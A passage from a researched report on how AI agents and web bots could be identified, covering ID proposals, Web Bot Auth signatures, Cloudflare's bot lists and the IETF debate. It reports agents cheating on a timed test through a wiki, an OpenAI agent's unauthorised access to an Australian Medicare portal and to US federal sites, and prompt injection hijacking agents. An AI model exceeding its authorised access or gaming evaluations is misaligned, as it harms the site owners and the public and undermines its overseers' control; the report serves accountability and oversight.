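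The sender rules are about as open as those of the root programs. Google publishes its thresholds, and its error codes identify the requirement that a message failed. Decisions about individual senders are less open. CAs' incident reports are public, but Gmail publishes no record of why it distrusts a particular mail server, and often gives no private explanation either. This is partly because there are far more mail senders than CAs. Berezin's scan alone covers about 659,000 domains that receive mail. Providers could still give each authenticated sender its own grade and a reason for any refusal without publishing the formula. Spammers would use those answers to test their mail, so providers would have to decide how much extra spam to accept in order to give senders a fair explanation.

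## Why AI safety researchers want agents to be identifiable, 2024 to 2026

Sender authentication shows a mail provider which domain is responsible for a message. AI agents can also spend money, call people and start other agents, so researchers who study their risks want agents to be identified in more detail than email senders are.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one run of an agent for one user. The idea came from identifiers on physical objects, such as the tail numbers inspectors use to look up an aircraft's maintenance history and the serial numbers manufacturers use to recall faulty products. The model's name alone isn't enough to distinguish instances, which can behave very differently, for example if one has read a web page where an attacker planted instructions (prompt injection).

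The deployer, the company that runs the system, would issue the ID. The ID would contain a unique string and attributes such as the developer's published description of the system, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the system or that it created.

A site can rely on such an ID only if nobody altered it on the way, the named issuer wrote it, it belongs to the instance presenting it, and the issuer deserves trust. Encryption and digital signatures can deal with alteration and forgery. Chan and colleagues suggested tying an ID to one instance by adapting existing standards for labelling the origin of online content. They did not settle which issuers to trust, leaving that to later work. For website certificates, the root programs make that decision.

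### What an identity is for

One purpose of agent IDs is to trace harm to whoever ran the agent. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user sets up an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and it starts more agents at several AI companies to place them. The telephone company records each calling agent's ID. When victims complain, the police obtain the AI companies' logs and follow the links between IDs back to the original agent and its user. The telephone company has to verify only that a known deployer issued the ID, but the deployer has to know its customer's identity and keep records. The police can already trace internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time in this case.

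Without IDs, tracing agents can be guesswork. In September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, had his own agent search for the odd names these agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. His group traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, though anyone could have imitated the phrases. *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, includes a volunteer's account of an apparent agent searching newspaper archives, with the note "Model and operator unknown."

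A site may also need to know who authorised the agent. A bank that receives a payment request from an agent mainly wants to know whether the account holder approved the payment. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls this delegated identity. The account holder approves certain actions, an authorisation service issues a signed token that lists them, and the bank checks the token. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, it must give that agent narrower permission than its own. An agent that may spend $500 on a trip could let a second agent spend $200 on the hotel, but not $600.

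OAuth 2.0, the common method for giving an app limited access to an account, handles a single handover of access well. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain of handovers. They also cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared access keys, which show only that a request came from someone with the key, not which agent made it.

An ID could also carry a certification. Before sending an agent confidential data, a user might want proof that nobody has hijacked it. Chan and colleagues imagine a trusted third party that checks the agent's interaction history for prompt injection as it runs and adds the result to its ID. The certifier has to confirm that the agent it examined is the one now asking for the data, and it sees the entire conversation, which is a serious loss of privacy. Certifications and descriptions can also go out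 of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the description it published with the first version.

A site can already block a malfunctioning agent's address or access key, but the agent can carry on at other sites. With a common ID, several sites could report the same agent to its deployer, which could investigate and shut it down. The deployer would have to verify these reports, or a shop could get a rival's agent shut down with a false complaint. Cancelling the ID would not stop the program from running and visiting sites that don't check IDs. Sites that do check would have to learn of the cancellation quickly. Browser makers had the same problem with revoked certificates and turned to shorter certificate lifetimes. SPIFFE, a system for identifying programs that run on servers, also uses short-lived credentials, and Otsuka and colleagues rate it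 among the most mature options for authentication.

Site owners could also use IDs to share incident reports, but someone would have to confirm that the incident happened and that the named agent caused it. An attacker with a stolen ID could send spam in someone else's name, and Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to clear themselves. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

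### Who would issue the identities

Two papers from 2025 developed these ideas. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and several co-authors, included IDs in a larger plan, along with ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and co-authors, proposed extending OAuth and a related login standard. One token would identify the user, another would identify the agent, and a third would record what the user had allowed the agent to do. Sites could add this to their existing login systems, but a company that already runs many people's logins, such as Google or Microsoft, would then often be the one vouching for the user. That company could lock a person's agent out of many sites by suspending one account.

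Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and found no standard that covered an agent's identity from issue to retirement. Companies already sell products that issue or check agent identities, but these products use incompatible formats and different lists of trusted issuers. The researchers also found that no country had settled who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. They do not recommend who should issue agent identities.

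Chan and colleagues expected the adoption of agent IDs to require pressure. They wrote that software that inspects IDs could reject unsafe agents, much as browsers warn people about insecure websites. In a footnote, they attributed the spread of HTTPS to awareness of its benefits and collective advocacy, "despite a lack of centralized enforcement". This understates the role of Chrome's warnings and restrictions. If agent IDs spread in the same way, a few companies will probably decide what counts as a valid ID.

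The researchers recommended limited experiments with IDs for AI agents, which would be required only where an agent could do a lot of damage, such as in large payments or contact with people. They said other services could limit how many requests an agent without an ID may send, but should still let it in.

### The fear of platform control

Some people run agents on their own computers and so have no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues recognised that an ID requirement could lock these people out or force them to use a large company's agent, so they suggested a free automated issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt checks whether the applicant controls a domain, which is simple to verify. An automated issuer could check just as easily that someone controls a key, but a bank would learn very little from that about the person or the agent.

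In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar made the broader argument that if the companies that dominate search, communication and shopping also control people's agents, the agents will deepen surveillance and make it harder to leave those companies' platforms. They want agents that users control and that serve users' interests, supported by public access to computing power and capable models, open standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Kolt also co-wrote the 2024 paper on IDs, and the two positions are compatible as long as independent agents can get IDs that sites accept. If a shopping platform recognised only its own agent's ID, it would meet a security requirement but also shut out competing agents.

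A persistent ID also creates a record of its user. Chan and colleagues compare such IDs to cookies, which companies use to follow people from site to site. Sites could use the record to rank users or refuse service to groups they associate with fraud, and a government could force a deployer to reveal who was behind an agent. Anonymous credentials, which prove that a holder is approved without revealing who the holder is, could reduce this risk.

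### Identity without a central provider

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, try to avoid dependence on any one company. Their system uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which people can create for themselves, and a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. It is meant for agents that deal with other agents:

1. The agent's controller generates a public and a secret key and registers a DID on the blockchain, along with a document containing the public key.
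2. An issuer checks some claim about the agent, such as what it is able or allowed to do, and signs a credential that states it.
3. When the agent meets another, the other agent sends it a fresh random number. The agent signs this together with its credential, so an eavesdropper can't reuse the answer later.
4. The other agent looks up the DID on the blockchain and checks both signatures.
5. It also asks for evidence of the agent's current condition, such as its workload or context, because a credential issued last week may no longer be accurate.

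Xu and colleagues tested the system on Sepolia, a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain. Operations took seconds, and fees stayed below one dollar. This is cheap for an agent that works for months, but many agents exist only for a single task. CrewAI, a platform for running agents, processes over 100,000 groups of them a day. If each group had to register a new identifier for nearly a dollar, registration would cost almost $100,000 a day.

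The security analysis assumes that controllers and issuers do their jobs correctly, but issuers can fail, as DigiNotar did. Anyone can create a DID, so the identifier by itself proves only that a visitor holds the same key as on an earlier visit. To learn anything more, the recipient has to trust an issuer, and somebody has to decide which issuers are reliable. If most sites copied one popular list of trusted issuers, its maintainer would have much the same power as a root program.

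Revocation is also unsolved. A controller can replace the key in its own document, which helps if a thief has stolen the old one, but a dishonest controller has no reason to do so. Xu and colleagues' formal definition includes operations for requesting, issuing, presenting and verifying credentials, but none for withdrawing them. Decentralisation also gives websites and agents' owners no reason to adopt such a system before others do, and may make it harder to persuade them, because no company can require them to.

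### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI research team used an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models to look into medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

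Whether this was a hack is disputed. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's archived code directed visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login, which could explain how the agent got in. But OpenAI itself notified the government that the model had also found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of the server's program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

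Nothing published so far shows how the agent identified itself to the portal. Suppose every request had carried OpenAI's signature and an identifier for that particular run:

| Delay | Length | What a signed request could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Breach on 19 June until OpenAI's security team had recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | The portal's staff could have alerted OpenAI, if they had noticed anything |
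| OpenAI's record until its email to the agency, 10 September | At least 29 days | Nothing |
| Email until the Prime Minister's office knew | 9 days | Nothing |

Identification would have helped most in the first two months. Anyone at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, who saw strange requests in its logs would have known whom to call. OpenAI could then have gone directly to the right run. Instead it found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The health institute might also have recognised the agent and warned other agencies. These benefits depend on somebody reading the logs. An expert quoted in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) thought the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government had taken to detect the breach.

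A signature would not have closed off guest access or stopped the server from carrying out the agent's instructions. The agent was working for its real operator on an assignment that was harmless in itself, so it would have passed checks on both its identity and its authorisation. A portal that admitted only approved operators might well have had OpenAI on its list.

Some requests might also have reached the target site without the agent's signature. According to Martin, Transluce linked the same groups of agents to attack techniques that appeared in the records of urlquery.net. This service opens a web address on request and reports what it finds, so the target site receives the visit from urlquery. An agent's signature would have identified it to urlquery, but not necessarily to the target.

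The Australians also depended on OpenAI to tell them what it knew, and no law clearly required it to do so. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion and said they would welcome a legal requirement. OpenAI had sent its notice to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

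The Australian government plans to make AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that their developers did not intend. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that a new regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify it "rapidly". The government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for companies that do not take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. It expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

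The new law will need to cover detection as well as notification, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department that summer without the company's knowledge, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026). Operators therefore have to monitor their agents, and notices have to go directly to people who can act on them. If agents signed their requests, a site could compare an operator's disclosures with the site's own logs to check whether the operator was reporting everything. The AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page publicly summarises the Medicare case but gives no identifier that another site's owner could search for.

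### When a missing identity means something

An identity shows who is responsible for a request, but not whether the request is safe. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model can respond differently to the same input, so checking what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) add that a site can't even be sure an AI model is involved, because an ordinary script can use an agent's credentials. They propose reading-comprehension puzzles that are easy for models but hard for simple scripts. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens, the small units of text that models process. Passing the test is evidence that a model took part, but harmful agents can pass it too.

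A harmful agent can also simply leave out its ID. Whether that gives it away depends on how many honest agents have one. Suppose a site gets 10,000 requests from agents, of which 500 are harmful, and no harmful agent identifies itself:

| Harmless requests with an ID | Harmless requests without one | Share of unidentified requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,550 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 9.5% |
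| 90% | 950 | 34% |
| 99% | 95 | 84% |

The figures are illustrative, but the pattern is the one Ozment and Schechter described for signed email. When 10% of harmless requests carry an ID, a site that refuses unidentified agents turns away 17 harmless requests for every harmful one. When 99% carry one, the site turns away few harmless requests, but honest operators have few reasons to adopt IDs until sites start refusing agents without them. Some harmful agents will also have valid IDs, as spammers have valid DKIM signatures, and refusing unidentified agents won't stop them.

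A site that wants to refuse unidentified agents also has to recognise them, since an agent using an ordinary browser can pass for a person. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to shopping pages by twelve people and nine automated set-ups, and their classifiers sorted people, bots and agents correctly 95.8% of the time on average. That is good for a small trial, but a shop that wrongly blocked 4% of a million human visitors would turn away 40,000 people. Better detection needs large and varied samples of traffic, and Xu and Li think this need may favour companies that already see much of the web. A large CDN has such a sample and can start refusing unidentified agents at many sites on the same day.

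## Signed requests and the first lists of approved agents, 2025 to 2026

A CDN that refuses every unidentified agent will turn away honest ones too, unless they have a reliable way to identify themselves. Cloudflare proposed one, called Web Bot Auth, in May 2025. A bot or agent signs the requests it sends, and the website checks the signature. Cloudflare argued that the older ways of identifying bots didn't work well enough. Anyone can copy a bot's user-agent string. An operator can publish the IP addresses its bot uses, but the addresses change, and unrelated companies share them when they rent servers from the same provider. Agreeing on a password with each website might work for an operator with ten partners, but not across the whole web.

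### One request, step by step

Willison, a software developer, published a request that came from ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates a browser for its user, on 4 August 2025. The user-agent string described a browser on a Mac, while another line of the same request gave the operating system as Linux, so the string was little help in working out what had sent it. The signature was in three headers, the labelled lines that accompany a request:

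| Header | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address chatgpt.com | Shows where to find the public key |
| Signature-Input | Covered parts: the site's name, the method, the path and the Signature-Agent header | Shows what OpenAI signed |
| | Creation time (20:53:58 UTC) and expiry time (21:53:58) | Limits how long anyone can reuse the signature |
| | A key ID, computed from the public key | Picks out the right key |
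| | A random string, called a nonce | Lets the site spot a repeated request |
| | The tag "web-bot-auth" | Gives the signature's purpose |
| Signature | A long number computed with the secret key | Lets the site check all of the above |

The method is the kind of request, such as fetching a page or submitting a form, and the path is the part of the address after the site's name. The whole exchange works like this:

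1. OpenAI generates a matching pair of keys and keeps one of them secret.
2. It publishes the other in a key directory, a small file at a fixed address on chatgpt.com.
3. For each request, its software writes out the covered parts, the two times, the nonce, the tag and the key ID as one text, and signs that text with the secret key.
4. The software adds the three headers and sends the request.
5. The website, or the CDN in front of it, fetches the key directory from chatgpt.com, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key with the right ID.
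6. It writes out the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed a covered part on the way, the texts differ and the check fails. It also fails if the signature has expired.

A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the August 2026 version of the protocol, require it to cover at least the site's name or the full address. If it covers only the name, anyone who sees it can reuse it for any page or form on that site until it expires. HTTPS hides the signature from a snooper on the network, but not from a CDN that decrypts the request. OpenAI's signature also covered the method and the path, so a thief could have repeated only the same kind of request to the same page. To protect a form's contents, such as a delivery address, an agent must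 add a fingerprint of them to the request and sign that too. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. They recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and OpenAI's lasted one hour.

### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the site knows that the request came from someone holding the private key that matches a public key on chatgpt.com. The signature does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can register a new domain and start again, as spammers do with DKIM. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them across visits.

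The site can rely on the address because chatgpt.com presents an ordinary web certificate when the site fetches the keys. Agent identity therefore depends on the same CAs and root programs as the rest of the web. No one has to build a second hierarchy of CAs, which mutual TLS would now need because of Chrome's rule on client certificates. However, a false certificate for chatgpt.com could help an attacker pass off an agent as OpenAI's.

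The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. An operator can only delete it from the directory and wait for other companies' saved copies to expire, which can take up to a day with the settings in the specification's sample directory.

Meunier and Major also write that a site can infer nothing about a sender from a missing signature, and that their protocol gives a site no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. That is fair only while very few senders sign their requests. Cloudflare's own position is less neutral, since its *Building a better Internet with responsible AI bot principles* proposes that cryptographic verification eventually replace user-agent strings and IP addresses for identifying AI bots.

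Under the protocol, each site decides which signers to admit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how site owners can recognise a newer OpenAI browser by its signatures and let it through their CDN or firewall. Site owners could make this decision for every agent, but few are likely to, just as few people edit their browser's root store. Most will probably use the list of whichever company filters their traffic.

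### Cloudflare's approved bots and agents

Cloudflare already had a public list of verified bots when it proposed the signatures. A verified bot usually does one job for its operator, such as indexing pages for a search engine. According to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, the bot must identify itself accurately and securely, do only what its operator says it does, and not behave abusively. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare added signatures as another way for an operator to prove a bot's identity.

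Agents didn't fit this scheme well, because each user gives them different jobs. In late August 2025, Lee announced a separate category called signed agents in *The age of agents*. To qualify, an agent must generally take its instructions from an end user, have its requests signed by the company that provides its browser, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first group consisted of ChatGPT agent, the payments company Block's open-source agent Goose, and two services that rent out browsers in the cloud, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

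Cloudflare put its own cloud browser, Browser Rendering, in the new category on the same day. The product is similar to Browserbase and Anchor Browser, so Cloudflare was judging its competitors as well as itself. It admitted both competitors from the start, but the conflict of interest is much like the one Google has with its own certificate authority.

An operator needs a Cloudflare account to apply, because the form is in Cloudflare's dashboard. For the first year, applicants often heard nothing and had to email support to find out whether anyone had looked at their application. Cloudflare then introduced a way to track and edit applications (*BotBase for Operators*, 2026). Rijo's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) reports that yearly applications had grown about sevenfold since 2023 and that Cloudflare had built an automated system to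 review them. The dashboard now marks each application as waiting, accepted or rejected. Rejected applicants have more recourse than Gmail offers someone running a family mail server. They get a reason and can fix the problem and reapply, although Cloudflare also decides the new application.

An approved agent gets a page in Cloudflare's public directory and a label that Cloudflare's customers can use in their security rules, but each site owner can still refuse it. Approval has also become less valuable. Cloudflare used to let all verified bots through automatically, but The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* reports that a bot's category now determines whether it gets in. Cloudflare now gives every customer separate controls for search bots, agents and bots that collect training data, according to its *Your site, your rules* (2026). On domains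 that have joined since 15 September 2026, the default settings admit search crawlers to pages with advertisements but block agents, even those with a perfect record. Site owners can change these settings.

In September 2026, Cloudflare also added an "Accountable" label, part of a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft that is meant to let sites refuse AI training and stay in search results (Cloudflare, *Have it both ways*, 2026).

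Independent developers objected to the lists early on. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) welcomed signatures as the right long-term basis for holding automated traffic accountable. But he objected that Cloudflare had made itself both arbiter and gateway, which he thought was good for reliability on its network and for its business but bad for an open system. He also criticised Cloudflare for removing inactive bots and for its volume thresholds, which can exclude a developer whose agent makes thirty requests a week, even if every request is correctly signed.

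### Removing one bot and grading the others

In August 2025 Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Cloudflare said that Perplexity had tried to fetch pages from sites that had opted out, and that when those sites blocked its declared crawler, it tried again with a user-agent string that looked like Chrome on a Mac. Cloudflare also added rules to help its customers block the disguised traffic.

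Perplexity disputed this, saying Cloudflare had mistaken requests from Browserbase's cloud browsers for Perplexity's. Later that month, Browserbase was among the first signed agents. If Browserbase had signed its requests during the dispute, site owners could have checked part of Perplexity's claim in their logs. The signatures would have shown which requests came from Browserbase, but not which of its customers had ordered them.

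Cloudflare had gathered the evidence, written the rules and made the decision, much as Google did with Symantec. Because Cloudflare published its reasons, Perplexity could dispute them in public, but it had no independent body to appeal to.

Removal is a crude penalty, because a bot is either on the list or off it. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a graded alternative on 16 October 2026. Cloudflare now checks whether approved bots respect robots.txt, the file that lists pages a site wants bots to avoid, and whether they slow down when a site returns error 429, "Too Many Requests". It will use these observations to assign each bot a published "trust band", and will later let customers choose the band below which they treat a bot's traffic differently. Rijo reports that the measuring system is already running inside the company, but that Cloudflare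 has given no date for the customer controls.

Trust bands would be more transparent than Gmail's judgements of mail servers, because Cloudflare plans to show which observed behaviours put a bot in its band. Judging bots on weeks of conduct also avoids treating proof of identity as proof of good behaviour.

But the tests measure whether bots obey site owners, which isn't quite the same as whether they are harmless. Suppose a consumer group's bot checks a shop's prices once a day, on pages that the shop's robots.txt file closes to bots. The bot barely burdens the shop and may help the public, yet it would fail the test on every visit.

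Small operators would also have the same statistical problem as small mail senders. If a bot has obeyed n instructions out of n, the true rate at which it disobeys is, with 95% confidence, below about

3 / n

If Cloudflare observed a large crawler a million times without a violation, it could infer that the crawler disobeys at most three times in a million. After 100 clean observations of a university's crawler, it could infer only that the crawler disobeys less than 3% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean observations, or two months at 50 a day. Cloudflare's method may well differ, but a customer who demands high certainty will shut out small bots.

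### Lists that anyone can publish

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposed a simple format that would let others publish their own lists of agents. Cloudflare developed the format with Amazon's AgentCore, a platform for running agents. Each list, called a registry, is a text file with one web address per line, each leading to an agent's keys. Anyone can write one and put it on a public server, and a site can use several at once. For example, a university library could publish a list of research crawlers, and a museum's website could admit everything on it without asking Cloudflare.

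Each agent can also publish a card with details such as its operator's contact address, its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) sets out the June 2026 version of the format, which makes nearly all of these details optional. Operators write their own cards, so someone still has to check whether the agent behaves as its card says.

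Amazon had a practical reason to take part. Its platform, AgentCore, signed requests with one key for all its customers, so a site could recognise the platform but not the individual agents on it. Amazon planned to give customers their own keys, and other companies would then need a way to find thousands of keys. Separate keys would also have helped in the Perplexity dispute, where the question was which customer was using a shared browser.

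An open format makes it easy to publish a list, but vetting the agents, answering complaints and removing those that misbehave takes more work. Anyone may compile a root store too, yet most software copies one of a few. Cloudflare already publishes the agents it trusts in the registry format, so copying its list is the easiest option for a small site. Agent lists might vary more than root stores, because a site loses less by refusing an obscure agent than a browser does by refusing a CA that thousands of sites use. But because they lose so little, site owners also have little reason to look for a second list.

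Guerreiro and colleagues also let a registry's operator restrict who can read it. Companies may want this to protect their customer lists, but an agent's developer could then be missing from a list that many sites use and have no way to find out.

### The dispute at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for internet protocols, held a first meeting on bot authentication in Madrid in July 2025. Site owners had a strong case for it. According to the meeting notes, *Web Bot Auth BOF*, Chris Needham of the BBC said that bots made 23% of the requests to bbc.com, even though the BBC used robots.txt to keep some away. He said the BBC served bots between 10 million and 100 million pages a day, and that smaller sites were getting overwhelmed. Few bots published their network addresses, and those addresses kept changing. He wanted bots to have a stable identity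 so that the BBC could enforce its licences, and he wanted to know what each bot was for. Asked whether this would stop AI systems from misquoting the BBC, he said it would not.

Automated traffic has since grown. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, puts the share at 57.4% of requests. These figures cover all the automated traffic that sites have to sort, including search engines and attackers, so they don't measure how much comes from AI agents.

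Participants worried from the beginning about creating new gatekeepers. The group's *DRAFT Charter* said that the design "should not introduce any new 'choke points'" around the identity of bots, and called for particular attention to barriers for new bots and sites. The approved charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, is weaker. It commits the group to consider the added burden, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". Web Bot Auth can easily meet that standard because it doesn't require signatures to pass through Cloudflare. Any bottleneck will come from the lists that companies build on top of the protocol, and the charter rules out work on "tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots".

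That exclusion was reasonable, since engineers from competing companies were unlikely to agree on which bots are good. But it leaves private companies to judge reputation, and Cloudflare didn't need the group's approval when it announced its trust bands a year later.

The disagreement peaked at a meeting in Montréal on 4 November 2025. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), several experienced engineers asked what problem the group was trying to solve, and the chairs dropped the planned presentations of detailed proposals to discuss that question. Eric Rescorla said that the internet is for its users and that he did not want to kill anonymous browsing. He preferred protecting sites from any client that sends too much traffic to helping them tell bots apart.

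Others kept returning to Daniel Gillmor's example of Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, which might want a bot to see the prices that a shop shows to an anonymous customer. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it better prices. Samuel Schlesinger called the example very compelling. Gillmor also doubted that signatures would end the contest between sites and disguised bots, and if they didn't, he thought they would mainly give well-resourced companies a fast lane. Alissa Cooper asked whether anyone cared about a bot's identity or only about its behaviour, and she thought identity was a poor proxy for behaviour. She said commercial operators would be fine, so the group should concentrate on independent operators with good intentions and little money.

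Sarah McKenna, who runs the web-scraping company Sequentum, predicted that sites would block their opponents. Her slides, *Mission-Critical Web Data Use Cases & Web Bot-Auth Implications* (McKenna, 2025), give the hypothetical examples of Walmart blocking Amazon, X blocking a group that monitors hate speech, and governments blocking watchdogs. Her company depends on access to other people's sites, but that doesn't make the prediction wrong. She proposed accrediting companies that handle data responsibly, along the lines of existing security audits. That would make the accreditor the gatekeeper instead of the site owner.

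Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare admitted that the proponents had jumped to a solution, but said they also wanted bots to get fair access to the web. Mark Nottingham, who in Madrid had presented Cloudflare's original case for the work, saw benefits in the approach but also a risk of centralisation, because bots' reputations would build up over time. John Levine compared the problem to spam and noted that email reputation was still imperfect after three decades of development. At the end of the session, David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun" and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

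Nottingham then tried to separate the uses that people disagreed about from the others. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, assesses what sites want to do and whether they need to know the person or company behind a bot to do it:

| What a site wants to do | Does it need a real-world identity? | How controversial is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit bots that send too many requests | No | Not very |
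| Admit some bots and refuse others | Yes, for lists of named bots | Disputed |
| Show bots different content | Usually | Likely to be, if the bot's operator hasn't agreed |
| Check whether bots follow its rules | Not necessarily | Apparently not |
| Leave bots out of visitor statistics | No | Apparently not |
| Recognise services it uses, such as uptime monitors | Yes | Apparently not, but perhaps outside the charter |

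Reducing load, which was a large part of the BBC's complaint, is among the least controversial uses and doesn't require identifying anyone. Approval lists are for the disputed use of admitting some bots and refusing others.

The harm signatures could do to Consumer Reports depends on how sites treat bots that don't sign. Signing is voluntary, and a shop can already block Consumer Reports by IP address if it recognises the traffic. As Nottingham points out, a bot that looks like an ordinary browser can probably still see what a customer sees. The problem becomes serious if sites get good at detecting automated visitors and start refusing all those without a signature. Cloudflare sells such detection and wants AI bots to identify themselves cryptographically, so the worry is reasonable, even though nobody in Montréal proposed making signatures compulsory.

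The proponents' best answer to the fast-lane objection is that the present system already favours the rich. A bot's reputation is tied mainly to its IP addresses. Dedicated addresses are expensive, and a small operator who rents servers loses its reputation whenever it changes provider. A key pair is free and moves with the operator, which is a real advantage over IP lists. But although Web Bot Auth, like DKIM, makes it easy for an operator to prove its identity, becoming trusted is no easier than before.

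The group did fix some technical problems. In Montréal, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can post someone else's public key on their website. A site that looked up keys only by their ID might then attribute a request to the wrong operator. The August 2026 specification requires sites to check the address and the key as a pair.

The IETF group has been slower to produce a standard. Its charter called for the protocol to be ready for the IETF's final review in April 2026 and the operational advice in August. On 6 August, a few weeks after the July meeting, the protocol was still an individual proposal that the group had not formally adopted. The IETF still listed the group as active in early September. Companies have used the protocol despite the delay. In October 2025, Cloudflare counted Vercel, Shopify and Visa among those implementing it, and one of the latest version's two authors works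 at Google.

### One account behind a shared agent

A signature identifies the agent's operator but not the individual user, which limits its use against some kinds of abuse. Suppose 10,000 people use the same agent service, and five of them use it to try stolen passwords at a shop. All the requests carry the service's signature, so the shop must either block the service and turn away 9,995 honest users, or admit it and let the five continue. Cloudflare had earlier noted that blocking an agent platform would also stop people who only wanted to order a pizza.

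On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) set out a broader plan for agents that run on an operator's computers and hide their users from the site. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes its central idea, the "Intermediation Principle", which holds that users and sites should have the same business relationship and security responsibilities whether or not an agent stands between them. For example, if a shop could ban a customer who visits in person, it should be able to ban the same customer when they visit through an agent.

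Cloudflare's customers can already tell apart accounts that use the same agent with Hashed User IDs, which Cloudflare had introduced by April 2026 to fight fake and stolen accounts. Cloudflare computes an identifier for each account at a website, and the identifier differs from one domain to the next. If five accounts were behind a shop's failed logins, the shop would see five identifiers and could block those accounts while everyone else kept using the same agent. The method requires an account, so it does little for a newspaper whose articles agents read without logging in.

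This is much fairer to honest users than blocking the whole service, but it also gives Cloudflare more information. The signature shows Cloudflare which service sent a request and which site received it. The user ID also lets Cloudflare follow one customer's account through many agent visits to that site. A customer has a different identifier on each domain, so two shops can't compare identifiers to find a customer they share. But Cloudflare computes the identifiers for both shops and decrypts the traffic to both, so the separation depends on Cloudflare's conduct and security. Someone who obtained the method and any secret it uses could also test whether a known email address matched an identifier.

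Web Bot Auth's designers tried to keep individual users out of it. Meunier and Major forbid operators to tie a signing key to a particular person, and the IETF group's charter excludes authenticating an agent's user. Cloudflare's plan includes a four-level scale of user identity and a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, that will take the work to standards bodies. The coalition will need another group to work on user identity unless the IETF changes the existing group's charter. According to Rijo, Cloudflare has not named the coalition's members, so outsiders can't yet tell whether any member represents the people whose accounts would be identified. Cloudflare has also worked on anonymous credentials, which could let a site limit an abusive user without learning who that user is.

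## Ways to admit agents without naming them, 2022 to 2026

A shop can slow down a bot without knowing whose it is, as long as the bot can't return under a new name whenever it reaches a limit. The first large attempts to ensure this relied on the maker of the visitor's device.

### Vouching for the device

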